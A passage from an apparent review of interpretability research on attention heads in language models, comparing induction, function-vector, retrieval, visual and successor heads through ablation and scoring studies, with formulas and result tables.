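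$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

During training, a one-layer model then became much better at using its context, which ordinary one-layer models never did. GPT-2 showed signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the position of the previous "Marie" and the induction head attends to the next position.

Real induction heads follow the three steps only roughly. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes tests on two-layer models without MLPs. His group replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head was recovered. For the previous-token head, attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token recovered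 only about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

Causal scrubbing gives a more detailed picture of the paths involved. Researchers state which parts of a computation matter, then replace all the others with their values on a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the predictions should not get worse. On a similar two-layer model, the simple account of induction preserved 35% of the heads' benefit. When its parts were tested separately, the account of the values preserved 90% and the account of the queries 51%. A better hypothesis, in which queries and keys could depend on the last three tokens and first-layer heads could attend to copies of the current token, preserved 86%. So these heads seem to match short phrases as well as single tokens.

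### The induction score

Researchers usually find induction heads by running a model on random tokens that repeat, because a head cannot do well on such text by relying on familiar phrases. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$ followed by a copy, $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and added up a head's attention weights on the tokens that induction would predict:

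$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here $a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$ is the head's attention weight from a token in the second copy to the token that follows the same token in the first copy. They scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged it over 1,000 sequences.

A score for induction heads must measure attention to the token just after the current token's earlier occurrence. If a sequence repeats after $K$ tokens, that earlier occurrence is $K$ places back, but an induction head attends $K-1$ places back, as *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows in a small trained transformer. A score based on attention to the earlier occurrence itself would give a perfect induction head 0 and a duplicate-token head 1. This mistake is easy to make. Olsson and colleagues define the attended tokens as those that "were followed by" the current token, though their next sentence makes clear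 that they mean the token that came after it.

The induction score also leaves out copying, the other half of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to. Another head, which attends to the corresponding word in a translated sentence, scored 0.85 for its attention on random tokens but only 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1. A high induction score therefore describes a head's attention pattern, much as the label "direct-object head" does.

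### Loss at token 500 against token 50

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. They compared the average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = \text{loss}_{50} - \text{loss}_{500}$$

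(They subtracted in the opposite order and called the result the in-context learning score. The name and sign here are those of Yin and Steinhardt.)

They followed this difference through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, it rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50.

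The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they got better at predicting tokens that repeated an earlier sequence, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This timing suggests a connection but does not show what caused what. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might learn at this stage to combine heads across layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to appear together. For the largest models, they also had only about 15 snapshots of the training run, so two changes that happened at different times could seem simultaneous.

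"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) draws its strongest evidence from ablations on models of one to six layers. Each ablation set one head's output to zero and kept all attention patterns fixed. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. But fixing the patterns leaves out most of what previous-token heads contribute, since these heads work by changing where induction heads attend.

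Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Oddly, removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference in the small models without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model with worse ordinary predictions has more to gain from its context. Damaging a model can therefore increase the difference.

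The difference was also about the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, which a comparison of tokens 50 and 500 misses. The ability to learn new tasks from a prompt generally improves with size, so a measure that gives tiny and large models about the same score probably doesn't capture it.

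### Few-shot tasks in larger models

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples and then a new question. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested whether induction heads matter for this ability in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

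They ranked heads by attention on repeated random tokens and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, 1% is about ten heads. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Many of their tasks were artificial, so that the models could not rely on facts from training. In one, the examples label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and sequences without the repetition as "Bar". In another, the label depends on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four.

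| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% removed | Induction attention blocked in top 1% | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
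| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 76.8 |

Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B lowers its accuracy on repeated letters most of the way to chance. Accuracy on the simplest word-pair task barely falls until 3% of the heads are removed, when it drops to 69.4%.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples in the prompt improved a model's accuracy on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1% of heads cut this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. In sentiment classification, removing the top heads made the model do worse with examples than without. But in hate-speech detection, removing them had no more effect than removing random heads.

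The column for blocked attention shows a more selective experiment, in which the heads stayed in place but were blocked from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt, such as the labels of previous examples. In Llama-3-8B, this hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads, which is good evidence that the heads' contribution to these tasks depends on that attention.

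In InternLM2-20B, blocking the attention did more damage than removing the heads by mean ablation. One likely reason is that a head's attention weights must still add up to 1, so a blocked head puts its weight on other tokens and may write misleading information. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with a fairly neutral average.

Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their ranking is only a proxy for induction, and that removing some heads cannot show whether other mechanisms also contribute. A head with a high induction score might do something else on few-shot prompts, and the effect of removing it might come from losing that other function.

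### Function-vector heads

In 2023, Todd and colleagues and, independently, Hendel and colleagues found that a model's activations on a few-shot prompt contain a compact representation of the task. If the examples pair words with their opposites, a vector taken from certain heads, called a function vector, represents roughly "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task on a prompt without useful examples.

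Yin and Steinhardt call the heads that supply these vectors function-vector heads and find them by intervention, using the method of Todd and colleagues:

1. Run the model on many prompts for a task $t$, each with ten solved examples, and calculate the head's average output $\bar{a}^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ again with the head's output replaced by its average, and measure how much this improves the model's prediction of the correct answer $y$.

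In symbols, where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for that answer,

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

This is activation patching from a clean prompt into a corrupted one. The score does not depend on where the head attends.

The method for finding function-vector heads also gives them an advantage in comparisons on few-shot learning, because it selects heads whose output improves few-shot answers, while the induction score selects heads for their attention on meaningless text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced the problem by choosing heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others. But all of these were few-shot tasks, so some advantage probably remains.

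### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

The scores are nevertheless correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads have higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and the top induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score. Removing enough heads in order of induction score will therefore remove function-vector heads too.

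They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads. When they did not control for the correlation, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy most, and removing induction heads lowered it more than removing random heads. To that extent, the results agree with Crosbie and Shutova's.

Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads still damaged accuracy severely. They conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads and that earlier studies attributed to induction heads the effects of heads that score highly on both measures.

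That is convincing for their own models and tasks, but it may not fully explain the damage that Crosbie and Shutova found. In the seven models without overlap, sparing the top function-vector heads makes no difference when ablating only the top 2% of induction heads, because the same heads are removed either way. It starts to matter when the ablation extends further down the ranking. Crosbie and Shutova did great damage by removing just 1%, which is about ten heads in Llama-3-8B. For the correlation to explain this, several of those heads would also have to be strong function-vector heads, and neither study tested that.

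Differences between the tasks may explain more of the disagreement. To recognise "X H X H", a model has to match repeated letters, which is close to what induction heads do on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used natural-language tasks, where a representation such as "give the opposite" is more useful. The blocked-attention experiment does not settle the disagreement either, because a function-vector head might also get its information by attending to the labels of earlier examples.

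### Two measures, correlated scores and model size

Yin and Steinhardt think their results conflict with those of Olsson and colleagues mainly because the two groups measured in-context learning differently. Removing function-vector heads affected few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference instead, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Both groups could therefore be right about what they measured, since induction heads copy earlier text, which helps predict names and phrases that recur in a long passage.

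In the models below 160 million parameters, however, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference little more than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in small models. But they used a different method, removing one head at a time with frozen attention, and many of their models had no MLPs.

The correlation between the two scores is also part of the explanation, and so is model size. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. Function-vector heads mattered more in larger models, which ablations on small models could not have revealed.

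### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads in the Pythia models, using eight snapshots from each model's 143,000-step training run. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared and continued to rise afterwards.

Early in training, many of the heads that later became function-vector heads had high induction scores, comparable to those of the specialised induction heads. These scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. A researcher who labelled these heads by attention at that stage would have called them induction heads, a label that would no longer have fit by the end of training.

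Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model develop function vectors and then gives way to them. Or the heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores fall only because their attention patterns become more varied. They consider the second explanation less likely, because removing function-vector heads that have no notable induction score still does a lot of damage. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction cannot be a necessary step for every head. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

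### Stronger induction without better learning

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training a model to have more of them might make it better at this. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested the idea in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed snippets into the training text, each consisting of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other models received snippets with the second half in reverse order, or a mixture of both types. Models of the same size trained with the same amount of computation.

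The snippets reliably increased induction activity but did not reliably improve few-shot performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with forward copies averaged 23.9, against 23.6 for the one trained only on natural text. On simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the model trained only on natural text did best among the largest models. The low benchmark averages suggest that many of the standard benchmarks were too hard for models this size, so the simpler tasks are probably better evidence.

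Sabry and Belz also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This harmed few-shot performance more than removing random heads did, and the models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop. The models with more induction activity depended less on their strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz think that the snippets spread induction over more heads, which could then replace one another. A head's high induction score is therefore not a measure of how much the model depends on it. Since the comparison was with random heads, function-vector heads may again account for some of the damage.

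Even for plain copying, it can be hard to tell which components are responsible. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts of the form "A B C D … A B C", where the model should answer "D". They searched automatically for the connections between components that five Pythia models need for this task, and repeated the search with common and rare tokens.

The search found different connections for tokens of different frequency, and even across repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency. But the connections found with one group of tokens generally worked for the others. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections that most frequency groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits perform the same computation and that the search returned one of several sets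 of connections that would have worked.

Testing a circuit with every outgoing connection of its selected components, instead of only the connections the search had selected, raised its measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

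## Retrieval heads and other heads chosen by where they look, 2024–2026

The induction score measures how a head attends to repeated random tokens. From 2024, researchers used similar scores to look for the heads that find information in long documents, and later in images. Removing the highest-scoring heads often greatly harmed the model's performance. But scores that seemed nearly equivalent selected different heads, and some heads with striking attention patterns hardly mattered.

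### Copying from a planted sentence

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the needle-in-a-haystack test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. The experimenter inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. According to one of their needles, no activity in San Francisco beats having a sandwich in Dolores Park.

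They checked every head at each step while the model wrote its answer. A head counts as copying a token if the token to which it gives the most weight lies in the needle and is also the token the model is generating. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies in this sense:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied. A head that copies 9 of a needle's 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, 3–6% of heads qualified, and 45–73% scored 0.

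They then masked the top heads and tested the models on new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. When they masked only the strongest retrieval heads, the answers lost details, such as the park. With more heads masked, the models gave fluent but invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

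The effect carried over to more realistic questions. Masking retrieval heads in a Mistral model lowered its F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. Masking them made little difference when the model answered directly from memory. The score therefore finds a group of heads that the models need for literal copying. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the same definition.

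The score compares a head's attention with the output of the whole model, so it does not measure what the head itself writes. A copy suppressor such as L10H7 could therefore get a high retrieval score while making the answer less likely.

### Which heads make the list

A retrieval head copies only some of the time. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the two conditions separately at each generation step. Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 qualified at any one step, but 238 qualified at least once.

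Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each step with a fixed list of the 20 heads that had the highest average scores. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.35 and fell to 0.12 when they extended the fixed list to 100 heads. They conclude that even a long fixed list leaves out most of the heads that do the retrieving.

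The arithmetic instead suggests that the active heads, though they change from step to step, come mostly from a pool that the average score identifies fairly well. If 13 heads are active and the fixed list has 100, the similarity cannot exceed 0.13, even when the list contains all 13. A value of 0.12 therefore means that nearly all the active heads were on the 100-head list. By the same reasoning, at least 7 of the 13 were among the top 20 at an average step.

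These changes still affect the results of ablation. Lin and colleagues ran each step twice, first to find the active heads and then to generate the token with those heads masked. This almost completely ruined performance on the needle test. Masking the same number of heads from the top of the fixed list did far less damage, presumably because some of those heads were idle at the time and other, active heads were left unmasked.

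Changing the score changes the list of heads more drastically. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured attention from the words of the question rather than the answer, and added up all the weight on the relevant passage. They also replaced the artificial needles with 70 examples of questions about long chat histories. Only 8 of their top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were also in the top 32 by the original score. Masking their 32 heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the original 32 caused a much smaller decline, even though Wu and colleagues had designed their score around that test.

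*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used a simpler version of the original score, counting how often a head attends most to the needle without checking that the attended token matches the output. This score picked out 87 heads in OLMo-2-7B. Masking them cut accuracy on the needle test from 100% to 0%, while masking 87 random heads left accuracy unchanged. A stricter score, based on attention from the answer's tokens, picked out many heads that the simpler one did not. Of the heads selected by at least one score, 47% were selected by both in OLMo and only 22% in a Qwen model.

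A large drop after masking therefore shows that the model depends on the group of heads selected by a score, but the group may be incomplete or include heads that retrieve nothing.

### From attention to the answer's logit

The original score also requires the attended token to be the answer. The wording of a question often does not match the relevant passage, and a model may then have to work out the answer from the passage's meaning. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" while the model answers "Yuki". The original score gives this head no credit because the two tokens differ. In one of the paper's comparisons, the top head's average score was 0.97 on literal needles but 0.03 on NoLiMa, a version of the needle test designed to prevent literal matching.

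Their alternative, logit-contribution scoring, measures how much a head adds to the logit of the correct answer $y$ from each position $j$:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, f(x_j) \cdot u_y$$

This is one term of the sum that gave the name movers' direct contribution to "Mary", where $u_y$ is now the vector for the answer's logit. Unlike norm-weighted attention, $\phi_j$ counts only the part of the output along $u_y$, and it is negative if the head lowers the answer's logit.

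Gema and colleagues illustrate the difference with two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower". One gives it a weight of 0.30, but its output is at right angles to the direction for "Yuki", so its contribution is about 0. The other gives it a weight of only 0.08 and adds 1.3 to the logit. A ranking by attention would choose the first head, and a ranking by contribution the second. (The numbers appear to be illustrations rather than measurements.)

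A head might also raise the logit of "Yuki" from every position, perhaps because it favours common names. To exclude such heads, Gema and colleagues subtract what an average stretch of the haystack of the same length contributes. For a needle of $m$ tokens in a text of $N$,

$$S = \text{mean}\left(\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{m}{N-m}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j\right)$$

The mean covers the steps at which the model produces a correct answer token. In their worked example, again with made-up numbers, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 to the logit and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Twelve average haystack tokens would contribute 0.23, so the head's score at this step is 4.7 minus 0.23, or about 4.5.

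### Removing the heads with the highest contributions

Gema and colleagues scored the heads of six models on NoLiMa and ablated the top heads on 800 new examples. They graded the answers with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the correct one. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 with all its heads intact.

| How they ranked the heads | Top 5 ablated | Top 50 ablated |
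|---|---|---|
| Logit contribution | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Literal-copy score, measured on literal needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Literal-copy score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The heads with the highest logit contributions were thus much more important to this task than those with the highest literal-copy scores. Ablating the high-contribution heads hardly affected the models' arithmetic or recall of facts, so these heads were not needed for every task. It did worsen literal retrieval in five of the six models, though less than retrieval on NoLiMa.

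Gema and colleagues ablated each selected head by replacing its query with its average query, which makes the head's attention roughly even and keeps it from adapting to the question. They left the value and output matrices unchanged. The experiment therefore tests whether the model needs these heads to attend selectively. It does not directly test whether the model uses the part of their output that points towards the answer, even though the heads were selected for that part.

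The result may also be circular, since removing heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower that logit. In response, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as adding strongly to the answer from outside the needle, and performance stayed near its normal level. This control is weaker than it first appears, because a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit from inside the needle, as a copy suppressor would. Nobody would expect the model to do worse without such a head.

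### How much of the gain comes from the output

Unlike the literal-copy score, the new score includes the head's output, does not require tokens to match, and subtracts the contribution of the haystack. To separate these changes, Gema and colleagues repeated the procedure with the bare attention weight $\alpha_j$ in place of $\phi_j$. This control ranks heads only by how much more they attend to the needle than to an average stretch of the haystack.

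On Qwen3-8B, ablating the control's top 50 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148, compared with 0.292 for the literal-copy score and 0.000 for the full method. So about half of the full method's improvement over the literal-copy score on this model came from using the attention weights better, without any information about what the heads write.

The other models gave mixed results. Adding the output to the ranking helped on Qwen3-32B, where ablating 50 heads left 0.077 instead of 0.346, and on Gemma-3-12B. The two rankings did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B the attention-only ranking was clearly better, and ablating its top 20 heads left 0.118 instead of 0.369. Gema and colleagues conclude that the output mainly makes the selection more reliable across models. That seems right for five of the six models, but Gemma-3-27B is an exception they could only partly explain.

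One possible reason for the exception is that $\phi_j$ measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. If a head writes something that a later MLP turns into the answer, its direct contribution can be close to zero. An adjustment that estimates how later layers transform a head's output closed much of the gap on Gemma-3-27B when many heads were ablated, but the heads it ranked at the very top were less important.

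Gema and colleagues also compared their ranking with one from activation patching, which includes these indirect effects. They copied one head's activation at a time from a normal run into a run with a missing or scrambled needle. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 10 heads on Qwen3-8B and 3 of 10 on Gemma-3-12B. Patching one head at a time can miss heads that work together, so the low overlap does not prove that logit contribution chose the wrong heads. They accept that their results support the selected heads as a group, not each head individually.

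On other long-document tasks, the advantage over the literal-copy score was less consistent. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 heads with the highest contributions cut accuracy on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, from 0.55 to 0.08. But across six models and two such benchmarks, removing the highest-contribution heads did the most damage in only 6 of the 12 cases. On MuSiQue, removing the literal-copy heads did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

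### Heads that attend to images

Vision-language models divide an image into patches and treat them as tokens alongside the text, so a head can attend from a word to part of a picture. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that find the object a text describes. They asked models for the coordinates of a box around the object and scored each head by its attention to the patches inside the correct box.

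They compared eight versions of the score by masking the 20 heads that each version ranked highest. Adding up the attention weights or checking only the most-attended patch made little difference. Which tokens the attention came from mattered a great deal, with attention from the tokens of the model's answer picking more important heads than attention from the tokens of the question.

In eleven models, masking the 20 highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The models still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place. The same heads also mattered for questions about colours, counting and spatial relations. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking them lowered accuracy on one spatial benchmark from 78.2% to 36.9%, while masking random heads lowered it to 76.4%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures where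 the heads get visual information from, but not what they extract or how they transform it.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, varied these choices more systematically in Qwen3-VL-8B. They combined two types of question, three sets of attending positions and two collections of images into 12 scores, and took the top 100 heads by each. The table shows how many heads two lists typically shared when their scores differed in only one choice.

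| What changed | Heads in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the data) | 96–99 |
| Collection of images | 84 |
| Type of question | 55 |
| Attending positions | 49 |

A score can give almost the same list of heads every time and still depend heavily on a choice that researchers might consider minor.

Kadir and Sonntag then tested whether the model needed each set of heads. They blocked the heads' attention to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell on multiple-choice questions about photographs. It fell most, by 0.12 to 0.13, when they blocked two sets chosen by attention from the words of a request such as "Find the truck." It barely fell when they blocked 250 random sets from the same layers. Blocking the 100 heads with the most attention to images overall had no measurable effect, and neither did blocking most of the sets chosen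 by attention from the last token of the prompt.

Park and colleagues got their best results from answer tokens, whereas here question tokens worked best. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model that writes out coordinates can keep drawing on the image as it writes, but a model that answers with a single letter has to extract the relevant information earlier. Consistent with this, blocking the heads only at the question and the answer options hurt performance as much as blocking them everywhere, while blocking them only at the last position had no harmful effect.

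### When random heads do just as well

Some researchers test visual heads by steering them, forcing their attention onto a chosen part of the image and checking whether the answer follows. Gandikota and Bau, whose work Kadir and Sonntag re-examine, reported that answers followed their steered "gaze heads" 83.1% of the time. They compared this with a single random set of 100 heads.

Kadir and Sonntag steered many random sets of heads to find out how informative a single set is. They showed the model four photographs in a grid and directed the heads' attention first to the photograph with the right answer and then to a wrong one. The steering score is the difference in the probability of the right answer between these two conditions. Random sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads scored from −0.34 to 0.84. None of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than its random controls.

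With a spread this wide, comparing the selected heads with one random set could make them look far better or far worse by chance. The heads' layers and their attention to the image did not explain the differences. Kadir and Sonntag used a different task from the one on which Gandikota and Bau reported their 83.1%, so the experiment doesn't refute that figure, but it does show that one random set is a poor standard for it. Kadir and Sonntag's steering was also very strong, in effect all or nothing, and a small trial suggested that some of the selected sets might stand out from random ones under weaker steering.

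The problem is much smaller for masking. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked random sets of heads from attending to the image, the sets nearly always scored close to zero, so Park and colleagues' use of a single random control is unlikely to explain drops of tens of points.

### Two selective heads in TabPFN

Large models have so many heads that it is hard to compare two heads with equally focused attention. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The paper examines the heads that move information between a table's columns, of which there are only three per layer. In one of the paper's two artificial datasets, the model had to predict $a \cdot b + c$ from three columns of random numbers.

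Gupta and colleagues measured how selective each head was by the normalised entropy of its weights, which is 0 if one position gets all the weight and 1 if every position gets the same. In the first layer, Heads 0 and 2 were equally selective, both with an entropy of 0.22. Ablating Head 0 in that layer had almost no effect, while ablating Head 2 there had about five times the largest effect seen from ablating either of the other two heads in any layer.

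Entropy does not depend on where the weight falls, so the two heads may have attended to different columns. The result rules out selectivity alone as a sign of importance, but it doesn't show whether a full attention pattern would have distinguished the two heads. It also comes from two artificial datasets, and on the second, Head 2 had its largest effect in layer 16 instead of the first layer.

### Heads that attend where people look

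A heat map seems especially convincing when it highlights what a person would look at. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether heads that attend this way matter to a model. They used brain recordings and eye-tracking data from people who completed sequences of icons with patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next icon is B. They gave 17 language models the same patterns made of words or symbols.

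Two kinds of attention were common among the heads whose outputs most resembled the brain recordings. "Novelty heads" attend to the element that differs from the rest, such as the single B. "Repetition heads" attend to the repeated elements. In every model, novelty-like attention followed the shifts in people's gaze from one pattern to another, while repetition-like attention shifted in the opposite direction.

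Pinier and colleagues then ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-70B in several ways and removed the top 800, about 16% of all heads, by setting their outputs to zero. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.5% to 63.5% when they removed the 800 most novelty-like heads, but typically fell below 50% when they removed 800 random heads. Removing just the top 125 heads ranked by activation patching brought accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

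Across the 17 models, removing novelty heads did less harm on average than removing the same number of random heads. A random set of several hundred heads will include some that are critical to the model's performance, and ranking heads by novelty apparently tends not to select those. Pinier and colleagues also found no sign that the novelty heads were essential to other tasks. When they removed these heads from Llama-3.1-70B on eight further tasks, including retrieval and ordinary prose, the damage was below the median for random removals on seven tasks and within their range on the eighth.

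Nearly half of all heads also had this pattern, which the researchers defined as a correlation of at least 0.5 with a typical novelty pattern. An attention pattern that so many heads share is a poor basis for labeling them, however closely it matches human gaze. Repetition heads, whose attention looks less human, mattered more. At the worst point, removing them reduced performance by an average of 11 percentage points more than removing random heads, though this was far less than the 43 points for heads ranked by patching.

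## What a head does across ordinary text, 2023–2026

Most of the labels so far come from inputs researchers chose, such as repeated random tokens, sentences about two names, or a fact planted in a long document. These inputs can show that a head does a certain job, but not what it does on other text. Starting in 2023, several groups also examined heads on ordinary text.

Some heads turned out to have a more general role than their label suggested. The label "negative name mover" described how head 10.7 behaved on one kind of sentence. McDougall and colleagues traced this behaviour to copy suppression, the head's main role across GPT-2's training text. More often, a head had several unrelated roles. Researchers call such heads polysemantic, and heads with only one role monosemantic.

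### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". They found them from the model's weights, without using attention patterns. For each token $t$ in eight kinds of ordered sequence, including days, months, letters and numbers up to 200, they calculated the logits a head would produce if it attended only to that token:

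$$\text{logits}(t) = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

Here $W_E$ turns the token into a vector, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first layer's MLP, $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV circuit, and $W_U$ turns the result into logits. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets the highest logit of all the days. A successor head passes for more than half of the tokens. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though not in every model they tested.

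One head can handle several sequences because the model represents an item partly by the last digit of its position in the sequence. In Pythia-1.4B, the vectors for "2", "32", "February" and "second" share a direction. When the researchers replaced the direction for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth", the head favoured "eighth". Such edits worked less reliably for months and did not work for days or letters.

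They then examined the same head on 128 random passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. At each position, they mean-ablated the head's direct effect on the output and recorded whether the model's loss rose. Where it did, they used fixed rules to sort the cases into four behaviours:

- succession, as in predicting "15" after "14- and"
- acronyms, as in predicting "OSD" while attending most to "Defense"
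- copying an earlier token
- predicting a later item in a sequence that is not the next one, such as "third" after "first"

Succession accounted for 38% of the head's benefit to the model, and 29% of the benefit fitted none of the four behaviours. Including the head's influence through later layers lowered succession's share to 27% and the combined share of the four behaviours to 54%. The rules are based only on the text and where the head attends, so some matches may be coincidences.

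The fourth behaviour may just be imprecise succession, since the head's weights favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones. Acronyms are much harder to explain as counting. The number of roles the head has therefore depends partly on how one groups its behaviours.

The label better predicts which head matters when a text requires counting. In all 64 numbered lists, this head directly raised the logit of the right token more than any other head did. Gould and colleagues take this to mean that the head is necessary for numbering lists, but a large direct effect does not prove that, because other heads might compensate if it were missing.

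### All 144 heads of GPT-2 small

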